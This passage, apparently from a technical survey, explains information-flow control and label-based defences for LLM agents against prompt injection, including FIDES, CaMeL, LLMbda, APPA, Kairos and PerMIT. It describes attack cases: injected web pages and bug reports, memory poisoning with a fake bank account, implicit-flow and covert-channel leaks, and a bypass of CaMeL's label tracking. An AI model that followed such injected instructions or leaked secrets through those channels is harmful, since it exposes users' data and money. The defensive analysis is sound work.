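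The mistaken summary gets through because a join depends only on the inputs, and both files are trusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, for example by misunderstanding what the user wants. Biba called errors inside a program "internal threats" and left them to program verification, which checks that a program does what its specification requires. A free-form summary by a language model has no comparable proof. If a designer counted the model itself as an untrusted source, everything it wrote would be untrusted, and the label could no longer distinguish a summary of Ana's files from one influenced by the web page.

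### Clark and Wilson's objection

Businesses usually care about correctness more than provenance. In a paper presented in April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had served the military's need for confidentiality and neglected the integrity that commercial users needed. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they proposed a policy that combined well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

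A well-formed transaction changes data only through a procedure that keeps the data consistent. In bookkeeping, for example, a clerk enters a payment and the procedure records it in both affected accounts. The clerk cannot edit a balance directly. Separation of duties divides a task among several people, so the person who approves an invoice is not the one who pays it. The audit trail lets someone check later what happened.

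Integrity levels do not replace any of these. They can keep an outsider from changing the accounts, but they can't stop a trusted clerk from typing the wrong amount or stealing, because the clerk is working at the right level. Sandhu describes a lattice with the same limit, which Lipner designed for ordinary commercial data processing. It allowed 192 combinations of integrity and confidentiality labels, of which Lipner used nine. He still had to add rules from outside the lattice, including one that nobody could be both an application programmer and a user of the live system.

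For the altered invoice, a well-formed transaction could ignore the account number on the invoice and look up the supplier's number in the company's records. It could also refuse any amount that did not match an order. The agent could then start a payment from an untrusted invoice, because the attacker would no longer control where the money went. In terms of labels, the procedure endorses a payment request after checking it. The procedure would still pay a fraudulent supplier that someone had added to the records, so a second person should approve new entries.

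## Flows through decisions, and what a guarantee promises

A program can reveal data without copying any of it. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to book the large meeting room if file 2 mentions a signed contract, and the small room otherwise. The booking contains no text from the file. Chen isn't allowed to read file 2 but can see the room calendar. If Chen knows about Ana's request, the booking reveals whether the client signed.

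A check for copied text misses this flow because the information passed through a decision. Bell and LaPadula's rules would prevent it by restricting everything the assistant writes after reading the file, but they would also block harmless bookings. Other methods are more precise, and their guarantees vary in strength.

### A branch not taken

Denning illustrates the problem with a single statement:

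`if a = 0 then b := 0`

Suppose a is a secret that is either 0 or 1, while b is public and starts at 1.

| Value of a | Does the assignment run? | Value of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 |

Afterwards, b equals a in both cases. When a is 1, the program writes nothing to b, but anyone who knows the program can still work out a because b has not changed.

An implicit flow passes information through the branch or action that a program takes, whereas an explicit flow passes it by copying or computing a value. One statement can cause both. In `if a = 0 then b := c`, information flows explicitly from `c` to `b` only when `a` is 0, but it flows implicitly from `a` to `b` in every run.

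Where a program writes can also reveal information. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) gives the example of an array full of zeros. After `a[i] := 1`, anyone who searches the array for the 1 learns i. Similarly, an agent that sends the word "hello" to whichever employee a secret file names has revealed the name.

### A label for the current decision

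J. S. Fenton, at the University of Cambridge, designed an abstract computer called the Data Mark Machine that deals with implicit flows. As Denning describes it, the machine has a label for each variable and another for the program counter, which records the current position in the program. The program-counter label, P, is the join of the labels of all the conditions on which the current instruction depends. The machine works as follows:

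1. When it enters a branch that depends on c, it saves P and replaces it with P ⊔ C.
2. Before storing a value computed from a₁ to aₙ in b, it checks that A₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Aₙ ⊔ P ⊑ B. If the check fails, it skips the instruction.
3. When it leaves the branch, it restores the old P.

In Denning's example, the constant 0 is public, but P is secret inside the branch. Because secret ⊑ public is false, the machine skips the assignment to b, which stays at 1 whatever a is. Fenton proved that with fixed labels the machine does not need to check branches it does not take. The example shows why, since the machine would skip the assignment even if the program reached it.

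This no longer works if labels change with the contents of variables. The machine then raises the variable's label and carries out the assignment. Fenton found a program that defeats this version:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Here a is secret, and b and c start out public.

| | When a is true | When a is false |
|---|---|---|
| After the second line | c is false and public | c is true and secret |
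| After the third line | b is true and public | b is false and public |

The program ends with b holding a public copy of a. When a is true, the second line assigns nothing, so c keeps its public label even though its value now depends on a. The third line then branches on c as if it were public. A monitor that follows only the current run does not raise the label of c, because the leak comes from an assignment that did not happen. Denning found the same flaw in two real designs, ADEPT and Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, even though their labels could never go down.

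One repair, proposed by Fenton and separately by Gat and Saal, is to restore the old value and label of any variable whose label rose inside a branch, so that c would be false again before the third line. Denning had the compiler work out which variables a branch could change and insert an instruction to raise their labels whether or not the branch ran. A later rule, by Austin and Flanagan, stops the program when it tries to change a public variable inside a branch whose condition is secret.

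The flaw still turns up in systems for agents. CaMeL, a defence by Debenedetti and colleagues, has a language model write a program, then runs it in an interpreter that tracks labels. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested it with a program that emails an attacker if an account balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocked the direct version but let the email through when the program first passed the answer through two variables, as Fenton's program does.

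### Checking a program before it runs

A compiler can see both branches of a program, including the one that a particular run will not take. Denning and Denning used this to check programs in advance. The programmer gives each variable a fixed label, and the compiler applies three rules:

- **Assignment:** the join of the labels on the right must be able to flow to the label on the left.
- **Sequence:** if each statement is secure, so is the sequence, because the flow order is transitive.
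- **Condition or loop:** the label of the condition must be able to flow to the meet of the labels of all variables that the body may change.

One of their example programs reads flags from a public file and numbers from a secret file. Whenever a flag is true, the program adds the next number to a secret total and adds 1 to a public count. The compiler accepts the program because the condition is public, and so is the meet of the total's and the count's labels. If the flags came from a secret file, the compiler would reject the program, because the public count would reveal how many flags were true.

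Ideally, the compiler would reject a program only if some run could cause a forbidden flow. No algorithm can do this in general. To decide whether information flows from x to y in `if f(x) halts then y := 0`, the compiler would have to solve the halting problem. Denning and Denning therefore check the flows that the text of the program specifies, even if no run can reach them. If z may not flow to y, their compiler rejects the following harmless statement:

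`if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`

Errors at run time need separate treatment. Suppose a program keeps adding a secret number x to a total and writes the number of additions to a public file until the total grows too large for the machine and the program crashes. If the largest possible total is 1,000,000 and the last number in the file is 1,000, x is about 1,000. The loop's condition does not mention x or the total, so the program satisfies the three rules. Denning and Denning proposed switching off such errors unless the programmer declares a handler for them, and checking that handler for flows as well.

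Checking in advance is still used for ordinary programs. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives Jif, a version of Java with labels, as the standard example. An agent, however, usually has no complete program to check. Garby and colleagues compare the code that a model writes during a run to JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code that cannot be analysed in advance. The system must then track labels at run time, which can miss flows that arise from a branch not taken.

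### Noninterference

Noninterference states what all these checks are meant to achieve. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982. Choose an observer, and write s ≈ t if s and t differ only in data that the observer may not see. A program satisfies noninterference if, for all inputs s and t:

s ≈ t implies run(s) ≈ run(t)

Denning's example fails this test because the inputs a = 0 and a = 1 look the same to a public observer but produce different values of b. The definition considers only what a program does, so it accepts `b := a - a`, which a label check would reject. It also applies to integrity, where changing untrusted inputs must not change trusted results.

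Most practical systems aim for a weaker version called termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares only pairs of runs that both finish. It therefore ignores leaks that depend on whether a program finishes. For example, if a program loops forever when a is 0 and otherwise finishes with b equal to 1, someone waiting for the result can guess whether a is 0. It also ignores leaks from a monitor that stops a program before a forbidden step, since a stopped run does not finish either.

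In a simple case, the observer learns one bit, which may be tolerable unless someone can repeat the run. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL restarts failed programs in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. An attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time by adapting each attempt to the result of the last.

Language models add a second complication. They may answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing one run with another proves little. Suppose an agent sends a public email in half of its runs when the secret a is 0 and in nine-tenths when a is 1. A single run doesn't settle the value of a, but someone who watches many runs can work it out. Probabilistic noninterference therefore requires each outcome the observer can see to have the same probability whether a is 0 or 1.

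Garby and colleagues combine termination-insensitive noninterference with probabilistic noninterference and call the result TIPNI. A program might toss a coin and report the result, but run forever if the coin lands heads and the secret is 1.

| Outcome | Probability if the secret is 0 | Probability if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| reports heads | 0.5 | 0 |
| reports tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| never finishes | 0 | 0.5 |

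The secret affects only whether the program finishes, so a termination-insensitive definition should allow the program. A definition that requires equal probabilities among the finished runs would reject it, because tails makes up half of those runs in one case and all of them in the other. Garby and colleagues tried that definition first and found it wrong.

TIPNI instead requires a single set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, that is at least as large as both columns for every reported outcome. Here 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails meet this requirement. If one secret gave heads with probability 0.9 and the other gave tails with probability 0.9, the common set would have to add up to at least 1.8, so TIPNI would not hold.

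TIPNI also limits how much a secret can change the results. Half the sum of the differences between the two columns for the reported outcomes can't exceed the average probability of not finishing. Here, both are 0.25. If a program always finishes, the probabilities in the two columns must be equal.

### Explicit secrecy

Explicit secrecy drops implicit flows altogether. Take a run of a program and list the operations that it performed on stored data, leaving out the tests that led to them. Let g be the combined effect of these operations. Costa and colleagues, who take the definition from work by Schoepe and others, require that for any two data stores d₁ and d₂:

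d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

The statement `b := a` fails the definition because g copies a secret into public data. In Denning's example, the list contains only "set b to 0" when a is 0, and is empty when a is 1. Setting b to 0 has the same effect on b whatever a is, so each list is harmless by itself. The example passes because the definition doesn't require comparing the two lists.

Costa and colleagues claim that the agent loop in FIDES, their planner, satisfies explicit secrecy. The loop labels every message and tool result and checks a policy before each tool call. It can also enforce safety properties, which are rules that a monitor can uphold by stopping the agent before a forbidden step, such as making a payment after reading an untrusted page.

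The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The model is a deterministic function, so the same context always produces the same reply.
- The user's messages, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the choice of model are trustworthy. An attacker may tamper with the data that tools fetch from untrusted sources.
- The labels on the data are correct, and the system knows which stored data each tool may read or change.
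- The attacker cannot see the model's prompts and replies but may see the effects of tool calls.

The last assumption matters for Ana's meeting room. Costa and colleagues' confidentiality policy compares the labels of a call's arguments with the people who can read the destination. Suppose the assistant has one tool that books the large room and another that books the small room, and neither takes arguments. The policy then has nothing to compare, so it allows either call, and Chen learns one bit from the choice.

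An agent can reveal more by making more calls. With 14 such choices, it can reveal a four-digit PIN, because 14 bits give 16,384 combinations and there are only 10,000 PINs.

Costa and colleagues knowingly accepted these leaks. They argue that noninterference would in effect forbid any tool call that might write public data after one that might read secret data. After reading file 2, Ana's assistant would be unable to book any room on a calendar that Chen can see, even for an unrelated lunch. They note that web browsers make the same compromise, as does TaintDroid, which tracks data in Android phones.

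### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues prove the stronger property for LLMbda, a small formal language for writing agents. Its programs can send messages to a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value and every conversation has a label, and the conversation's label is the context label.

When the model replies with code, the interpreter runs it with the program-counter label set to the context label. Every decision in the code therefore counts as depending on everything the model has read. If Ana's assistant were an LLMbda program, its choice of room would carry the restrictions on file 2, even if the booking tools took no arguments. A calendar check that used this label would refuse both bookings.

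Conversations can also leak a secret through a branch not taken. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program sends a second message telling the model to change x to true. The program then asks for the value of x. If the secret is false, the second message is never sent, so the conversation and the answer stay public. LLMbda uses Austin and Flanagan's rule, which stops the run instead of adding the second message to a public conversation. An observer may still notice that the run stopped, but TIPNI permits that leak.

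The main theorem is that every LLMbda program satisfies TIPNI for every observer, including programs that run code written by the model. The proof uses an imaginary second interpreter:

1. As soon as the label of a computation rises above what the observer may see, this interpreter abandons the computation and substitutes a dummy value.
2. It never uses hidden data, so two inputs that look the same to the observer give the same probabilities.
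3. It produces every visible outcome at least as often as the real interpreter, because an abandoned computation can no longer run forever or fail.
4. Its probabilities are therefore the common set that TIPNI requires.

A computer has checked the proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, and the interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean. A further theorem connects this interpreter to the probabilities in the definition, assuming that each reply comes from a fixed probability distribution given the conversation. The security theorem does not assume that the model behaves well, because an attacker may control what it writes.

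However, the theorem covers only what happens inside the language. Garby and colleagues model tools and data sources as parts of the program and leave real external ones to future work. The developer must also label the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

A second theorem shows that an LLMbda program cannot release secrets by endorsing untrusted data, but it does not guarantee the integrity of what the program endorses.

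Garby and colleagues used AgentDojo's banking tasks to test an agent, written in LLMbda, that plans before it reads outside data and may endorse some of that data in its plan. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed endorsement and repeated the tests with two of the three models, every attack failed, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

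The small number of successful attacks is weaker evidence that labels work than it appears. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan would normally never call the tool the attacker needed, so planning before reading was generally enough, and labels mattered mainly in the other 47.

Under the stronger guarantee, the agent still completed 75 per cent of the tasks with GPT-5.2 when there was no attack. CaMeL completed 67 per cent with its policy checks off and 38 per cent with them on. The suite has only 16 tasks, so the difference between 75 and 67 per cent could be due to chance.

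### Is explicit secrecy enough?

Costa and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy and safety together are enough to stop most practical prompt injections. This is plausible for the usual attacks, in which injected text tells an agent to email a password or transfer money. Emailing the password needs an explicit flow, and a safety rule can forbid the transfer. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo that Costa and colleagues counted as prompt injections. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, so this result is little evidence of how FIDES would fare against an attacker who knows that it checks only the arguments of a call and designs an attack accordingly.

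Garby and colleagues reply that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because leaks through control can then be efficient. In an ordinary program, an attacker who wants to encode a secret in the order of operations must find existing code that does this. An agent can follow instructions in the data it reads, so the attacker can supply the instructions instead. For example, a web page could contain instructions for the assistant to read a PIN and book a large room for each 1 in its binary form and a small room for each 0.

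How serious this is depends on the integrity check. If every call with a visible effect requires a trusted context, the page cannot direct the bookings, and the remaining leaks come from the user's own tasks, such as the one bit that Ana's request reveals, which she may not mind.

But designers often relax the integrity check. In their tests, Costa and colleagues, like Kolluri and colleagues, let an email through if it passed either the confidentiality or the integrity check, so untrusted text could still influence which message was sent, as long as the messages contained only public data. They also applied the integrity check only to calls that they considered consequential. A web search might not count as consequential, even though a website's owner may be able to see the visit. Explicit secrecy therefore seems a reasonable compromise if the integrity check is strict, but risky otherwise.

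In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proposes a standard between the two. He agrees that noninterference is too strong, since a useful agent must let outside content influence what it does. His definition compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. Ana's booking would be acceptable by this standard because the reference agent would make the same choice, but spelling out the PIN would not be, because only an agent that followed the page's instructions would do it.

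Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard on finite runs if first reading untrusted data permanently removes its access to every tool that an injection could misuse. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. A real attacker might not keep to either condition. The rule is also about as restrictive as Biba's low-water mark.

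### Covert channels

Both guarantees describe the data that programs store or output, but information can also leave by other routes. Denning and Denning use Butler Lampson's classification, in which legitimate channels are a program's declared outputs and storage channels are other stored data that an observer can examine. For example, a program can reveal a secret number by locking that many files and letting someone count the locks. A system can control this by labelling the locks too.

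Covert channels carry information through something other than stored values, such as a program's running time, its effect on the load of a shared machine, its power consumption or the noise it makes. If an agent makes three extra tool calls when a file contains bad news, it takes longer to answer, and someone timing it may notice. Denning and Denning left such channels outside their method. They cite Steven Lipner's conclusion that closing timing channels is difficult at best, and may be impossible when users share a machine. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from their guarantee for agents.

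A refused tool call can also carry information. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that an agent may infer from the refusal that a protected file exists and pass this on in a later, permitted message.

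## Labelling an agent's sources, memory and destinations

The checks described so far require labelled data. Emails and web pages usually arrive without labels, so an agent's developer needs a way to work them out. Confidentiality labels can often be based on existing information. For example, the list of people who may open a shared document can serve as its reader set.

For email, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* uses the people on the message. In its example, Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered mail. Once the agent has read both messages, its reply has this label:

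{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore may not send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it.

Integrity labels depend on who could have written the text. For an email this is the sender, provided the mail system has verified the address. For a web page it is whoever controls the site. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) has the operator list the trusted files and outside services in advance, and treats everything else as untrusted and public. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers an experimental feature that labels content from public projects as public and untrusted, and content from private projects as private and trusted.

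Tools can also come with annotations from their developers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has annotations for tools that only read data, tools that deal with the outside world and tools that may destroy something. Microsoft suggests deriving labels and rules from them:

- Results from a tool that deals with the outside world are untrusted.
- Results from a tool that requires a login are private.
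- A tool that only reads, and has no contact with the outside world, may always run.
- A tool that reads from the outside world may run only if its arguments are public, because a search query also discloses something.
- A destructive tool may always need the user's review.

### One label or several

A tool often returns several pieces of data at once. In Costa and colleagues' design, a label on any part of a result covers everything inside that part, so a tool can label the whole result once or label each field separately.

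Suppose Ana's assistant searches her mailbox and finds a trusted message from Ben that only Ana and Ben may read, and an untrusted public newsletter. A single label for the whole result would have to be untrusted, with the readers {Ana, Ben}. The assistant then could not forward the newsletter to Chen, even though anyone may read it.

Separate labels for each field don't help much if the model reads the whole result, because the context label then covers every field. They help more if the system keeps some fields out of the planner's context.

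### Two checks before a tool call

Costa and colleagues give two rules for deciding whether a tool call may go ahead:

- **Trusted context:** a consequential call may run only if the join of the labels on the call and all its arguments is trusted.
- **Allowed readers:** data with reader set S may go to a channel with readers R only if S ⊑ R, which means that everyone in R is also in S.

In a basic planner, the call and its arguments all get the context label, because the model may have used anything in its context to write them. The table applies the rules to Ana's assistant and compares a policy that requires both checks with one that accepts either.

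| What the assistant has read | Email it tries to send | Trusted context? | Allowed readers? | Both required | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both files | summary to Ben | yes | yes | sent | sent |
| Both files | summary to Ben and Chen | yes | no | blocked | sent |
| Both files and the web page | summary to Ben | no | yes | blocked | sent |
| Both files and the web page | summary to Chen | no | no | blocked | blocked |

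The second row shows a risk of accepting either check. Chen receives material from file 2 without any attack, perhaps because the model misunderstood whom Ana wanted to include. Costa and colleagues note that we can assume a release in a trusted context is intentional, since no untrusted text could have caused it. This assumption is reasonable if Ana named Chen herself, but less reasonable if the model chose the recipients.

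Microsoft gives a policy of this kind for a tool that posts to Teams chat channels. It allows the message if the context is trusted. Otherwise it looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may read it. If some may not, it prompts the user with a list of the people who would gain access. Applied to Alex's mailbox, this policy would catch the reply to Marco only if the context was untrusted.

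The Teams policy also shows that destinations need labels. An email lists its recipients, but a chat message specifies only a channel, so the system must look up the channel's members when the agent tries to post. Links in the agent's answer are destinations that are easy to miss. Displaying one can send data to an outside server, so Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved servers as public channels.

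### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft added a version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it as an experimental feature, and according to Microsoft's documentation it is available only in Python so far.

Content is either trusted or untrusted, and it has one of three confidentiality levels: public, private or user identity, which covers personal data and passwords.

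The checks run in middleware between the agent and its tools. Before each call, the middleware compares the context label with the limits declared for the tool. After the call, it uses the labels on the result to update the context label. By default, it also replaces untrusted results with references, so that the main model does not read the results themselves. If a call breaks a rule, the middleware either blocks it or requires a person's approval, depending on the settings.

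Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker submits a report containing an instruction to read a file of secrets and publish it as a comment. With the automatic hiding switched off, the attack goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the report, and the context becomes untrusted and public.
2. The model follows the instruction and reads the secrets file. The middleware allows this, but the context becomes untrusted and private.
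3. The model tries to post the comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the middleware stops the call.

This works only if the developer makes the right declarations. They must label the data sources, either item by item or with one integrity label for everything a tool returns. They must also mark the tools that should not run in an untrusted context, and set the highest confidentiality level each sending tool may release. Tools that fetch outside data need an exemption so they can still run after the context becomes untrusted.

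Forgotten labels are a weak point. According to the launch announcement, an unlabelled tool counted as trusted and public, and Microsoft asked users whether the default should be stricter. The documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as failing closed, meaning that a mistake leads to a block. This is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. If the developer forgot to label the tool that reads the secrets file, the file's contents would count as public, and the confidentiality check on the comment would pass.

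The three confidentiality levels also cannot express Ana's permissions. Files 1 and 2 would both be private. If the email tool may release private data, the summary can go to Ben, but also to Chen or a stranger. If the tool may release only public data, the summary cannot go to anyone. The labels Microsoft proposes for MCP can list individual readers, so this is a limitation of the Agent Framework version and not of FIDES in general.

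### Tools without labels

A default label treats something unknown as if it were known. *APPA* instead uses partial labels, which consist of an established label and a list of sources whose labels are still missing. Combining two of them joins the established labels and merges the lists:

(A, U) ⊔ (B, V) = (A ⊔ B, U ∪ V)

Suppose Ana's assistant reads file 1 and then some meeting notes from a tool without labels. The established reader set is still {Ana, Ben, Chen}, and the notes go on the list. The assistant can keep working with the notes, and the system doesn't have to determine who may read them until the assistant tries to email Ben.

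The system then runs a cast, a procedure that the operator has registered for finding a missing label. Here, the cast might look up who has access to the notes. Each cast has a declared ceiling, which is the most permissive label it may assign. If the ceiling is {Ana, Ben, Dee} and the cast returns {Ana, Ben}, the label of the context becomes:

{Ana, Ben, Chen} ⊔ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}

The email may go to Ben. If the cast returned "anyone", the system would reject the answer for exceeding the ceiling and block the email. It would also block the email if no cast existed for the notes.

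*APPA* proves that a cast cannot loosen the established label. If every cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one, any call that passes would also have passed with complete labels. An overly permissive cast can still cause a leak, but the ceiling limits where the data can go.

### Recovering from a blocked call

Once the system has blocked an email because of its label, reading more data cannot help, because a join only adds restrictions. An agent without another way forward may keep retrying or give up. APPA's monitor therefore lists the available ways of continuing, which may include:

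- completing a missing step, such as logging a legal clearance before sending contract terms
- asking an authority, which may be a person or a program, to approve this one call without changing any labels
- replacing the data with a cleaned version, for example by removing personal details
- moving a planned read into a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that can return a limited result to the main one.

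A child branch helps only if the agent opens it before the main conversation has read the restricted data. APPA's monitor therefore computes what the context label would be after a call and checks that label before running the call. This also catches tools that read and send data in one step. For example, one of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer, and a monitor that checked only the context's current label would let it run.

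The APPA team tested the system with three models on two benchmarks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with the checks on. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks, the agents completed 87 to 91 per cent of the tasks. Matched agents that did not enforce the policy completed 88 to 93 per cent, but attacks succeeded in 30 to 38 per cent of their runs.

Recovery greatly increased the share of tasks the agent completed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88 per cent of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5 per cent without child branches and 35 per cent without the suggested remedies. Attacks still failed when these features were removed.

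Two configurations of FIDES from Agent Framework did much worse on Bench-Corp, completing 36 to 46 per cent of tasks and letting attacks succeed in 26 to 35 per cent of runs. But this comparison is poor evidence about FIDES in general, because the APPA team wrote the FIDES policies and left out several rules that the benchmark tests, such as limits on exact recipients. The team also designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's own features.

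The results were closer on AgentThreatBench, which the APPA team did not design. APPA's agents completed 64 to 77 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and ordinary prompts, the simpler FIDES configuration completed 72.5 per cent and APPA completed 64.2 per cent.

In a separate test of recipients, both systems withheld all 30 messages to unauthorised recipients. APPA delivered 24 of 30 permitted messages, while the FIDES configurations delivered none because their policies did not link each record to its permitted recipients.

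### Why memory needs labels

Many agents save notes for later conversations. Suppose the web page in the running example claims that one of Ana's suppliers has a new bank account, and the assistant saves the account number in a note. The next day, Ana starts a new conversation with a trusted context and asks the assistant to pay the supplier. If the note counts as trusted because the assistant wrote it, the attacker's account number will pass the integrity check.

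To prevent this, a note must inherit the labels of everything the assistant read before writing it. Costa and colleagues' planning loop does this for stored data. When a tool runs, every location it may write to gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read.

This can be more restrictive than necessary, as with Biba's low-water mark. If the assistant reads the web page and then saves Ana's favourite restaurant, that note is labelled untrusted too.

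Labelling tool calls may still miss some writes. An agent that can run code may write a script that saves a file, and the agent's software may not detect what the script does. Hempel and colleagues therefore run the agent inside a virtual machine, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. At the machine's boundary, their monitor, Kairos, handles every change to the user's working folder and every network request, whether it comes from a tool or a script. They require each file the agent writes to inherit the combined labels of everything the agent had already read, so that data cannot lose its restrictions between sessions.

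Kairos compares values instead of applying this rule to every outgoing request, because after the first untrusted read the rule would require it to hold nearly all requests for a decision. A recipient's address counts as trusted if it also appears in the user's task or another trusted source. To protect secrets, Kairos searches outgoing data for pieces of text from sensitive files. An agent could defeat this search by encoding the text, but Hempel and colleagues assume that it will not do so deliberately.

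A file can also lose its sensitive label if the agent moves it elsewhere before reading it, because the operator marks files as sensitive by their location. The rule about inherited labels does not prevent this, because the agent has not yet read the file when it moves it.

Kairos holds actions that its policy cannot approve and sends them to a second model for a decision. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, while the agent completed 85.1 per cent of tasks when there was no attack. When Kairos blocked all such actions instead, the agent completed only 42.7 per cent. AgentDojo simulates its tools, so the tests fed tool calls to the monitor through an adapter instead of running agents inside the virtual machine. They also did not test the rule about inherited labels separately.

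### Confirming what an agent remembers

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats only what the user typed and what someone has confirmed as trusted. The main model receives a placeholder for everything else in memory. If Ana's assistant tries to use her saved account number for a payment, PerMIT shows her the number, its source and her original instruction, and she can then confirm the number for use with the payment tool. A language model can also make these decisions in her place.

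Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design and have checked the proofs by computer:

- **Action integrity:** every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user has confirmed for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity:** take two runs that have the same starting state, user inputs and random choices but different untrusted memories. If the displays and confirmation decisions are also the same, the agent behaves the same way in both.

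The second property is a form of noninterference that allows untrusted memory to affect the agent only through what PerMIT displays.

A confirmation covers one value and one tool, but it does not expire and is not limited to one task. If Ana confirms Dee's address for a lunch invitation, the assistant may later send the summary there. PerMIT would not require another confirmation, so the system would still need to check whether Dee may read the summary.

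Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in an agent's memory and waits for a later conversation to trigger it. Without a defence, some agents let 80 per cent of the attacks succeed. When a language model made the confirmation decisions, no attack succeeded on any of the four main models. But even when PerMIT accepted every confirmation request, at most 10 per cent of attacks succeeded. Most attacks therefore failed for reasons other than the language model's decisions, so the results are weak evidence of how well a language model can spot a bad value. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work attacks designed to fool the confirming model.

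### When a source has the wrong label

The main objection to all these systems is that their guarantees depend on correct source labels. *APPA* assumes accurate declarations for tools, Jiang and colleagues assume that labels reflect where data came from, and Kairos relies on the operator's list of trusted sources. A ceiling on casts limits the damage from a missing label, but not from a wrong label that someone has declared.

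Labels can be wrong. If Ben accidentally shares file 2 with the whole company, its reader set will include Chen, and the assistant may send Chen the summary. A private GitHub project counts as trusted, but a developer may have pasted a stranger's bug report into it. Tool annotations come from the tool's developer, who may be careless or malicious.

One reply is that an attacker cannot change a web page's label by writing more persuasive text on it. Reviewing a list of trusted sources is also easier than predicting how a model will respond to every possible attack. If the labels come from existing permissions, some errors would cause harm even without an agent. For example, once Ben has shared file 2 with the whole company, Chen can open it directly.

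This last point applies less to integrity. Organisations usually record who may read a file but are less likely to record which passages came from outside. Trusting everything in a private project is a guess based on who can contribute to it, and one pasted email can make that guess wrong.

Labels that are too permissive are harder to find than labels that are too strict. Agent Framework has a trial mode that lets every call run and logs those that the rules would have blocked. Developers can use it to find labels that would stop legitimate work. But if someone has wrongly labelled a confidential file as public, sending it out breaks no rule, so the log will not show it.

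## What label a language model's output gets

Once an agent's sources have labels, the system still needs a label for the model's output. In an ordinary program, the code shows which variables went into a result, but a language model has no such code. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each output token from all the text before it. Any input token may therefore influence any output token, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues point out in *GIF* (2026).

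The safe rule is to give the output the join of the labels of everything in the context. If the messages have labels M₁ to Mₙ and the tool descriptions have label T, the output gets the label:

M₁ ⊔ M₂ ⊔ … ⊔ Mₙ ⊔ T

Costa and colleagues use this rule in their basic planner and call it sound but possibly too conservative. The rule applies to the whole output, so a one-word reply gets the same label as a full summary of the same inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats finding a more precise rule as an open problem and concludes that, for now, designers must assume that an output carries the labels of all the inputs.

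The decision to query the model can carry information too. Girrens and Wang account for this with a program-counter label like Fenton's. Their agent's plans can send data to a quarantined model, a language model without tools that reads restricted data and returns a limited result. The result's label is the join of the labels on the data and the program-counter label.

Deleting a file from the conversation doesn't lower the context label if notes that the assistant wrote after reading the file are still there.

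### Label creep in six steps

Label creep happens when labels grow during a computation until they block useful actions. Suppose Ana's assistant can take six actions: search the web, email Ben, email Chen, email Dee, book a room on a calendar that all four colleagues can see, and show Ana a draft. The first five require that the context is trusted and that everyone who would see the result may read the context. Anyone might see a web search, so it requires a context that anyone may read. Showing Ana a draft requires only that she may read it.

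Ana asks for help with a meeting. The assistant reads both files (a saved copy of the web page and Ana's private diary). Ana then asks it to invite Dee to lunch. The last column shows how many actions the system would block if either a trusted context or permitted readers were enough to allow an action.

| Step | New in the context | Context label | Blocked if both checks are required | Blocked if either is enough |
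|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's request | trusted, anyone | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | File 1 | trusted, {Ana, Ben, Chen} | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | File 2 | trusted, {Ana, Ben} | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Saved web page | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 5 | Ana's diary | untrusted, {Ana} | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
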